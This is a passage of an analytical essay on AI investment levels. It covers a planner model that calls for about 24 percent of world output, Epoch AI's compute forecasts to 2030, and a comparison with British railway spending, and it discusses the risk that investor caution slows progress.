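Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best level of AI investment for such a planner in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. The largest commitments they could compare this with, such as OpenAI's Stargate project, were about $500 billion. The planner would invest so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do much of their work.

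An optional addition to the model makes the planner uncertain. In one test, the planner starts out believing that AI is equally likely to be limited to 30 percent of tasks or able to do all of them, and it updates these beliefs as results arrive. Potlogea and Ho combined this with another addition, in which developers capture only part of the value of their research. Investment fell to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than anyone invests. The uncertain planner can cut spending after disappointing results, as real investors do. But while the technology was improving, it would never cut spending because a lender had failed or interest rates had risen.

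Potlogea and Ho are not sure why the gap between the model and reality is so large. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They also see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But companies keep only part of the value their customers gain, and British railway shareholders lost money on lines that were useful to the public, so the best level of spending for society as a whole doesn't show how much a private investor should spend.

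Epoch AI warns that its model's outputs depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. Users can approximate a funding shortage in the model by taxing hardware or capping the size of training runs. The web tool from Whitfill and colleagues is simpler and more useful for this purpose. It converts any path of spending, including a falling one, into a path of time horizons, subject to the weaknesses of their formula.

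Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates past growth in compute and concludes that the largest training runs of 2030 will probably use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters of chips costing around $200 billion. It calls investment the largest uncertainty in its compute forecast, and lists changes in investor sentiment, along with tight regulation, among the most credible reasons the trend might break. It also mentions war and a general economic downturn.

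Epoch AI's case for continued investment is partly circular. Better capabilities justify the investment, which pays for the compute that produces better capabilities. As support from outside this loop, Epoch AI cites two- to threefold annual revenue growth at the leading labs and spending plans that already cover the next generation of clusters, up to 2028.

The money has so far come in faster than expected. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's share price implied sales growing to about $200 billion a year, and by early 2026 the company was selling more than $80 billion of chips and other products in a single quarter. Capability has also improved faster than expected. The report's trend lines showed models solving FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027, and by September 2026 they were solving 94 percent of it.

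Plans that extend to 2028 give less protection against a later fall. British railway spending peaked two years after railway shares did. If the falls in AI shares in late 2026 make investors more cautious, compute growth may not slow until the data centers now under construction are finished, and capability progress may slow later still. Kokotajlo expects a slowdown at about the same time even if investors don't lose confidence.
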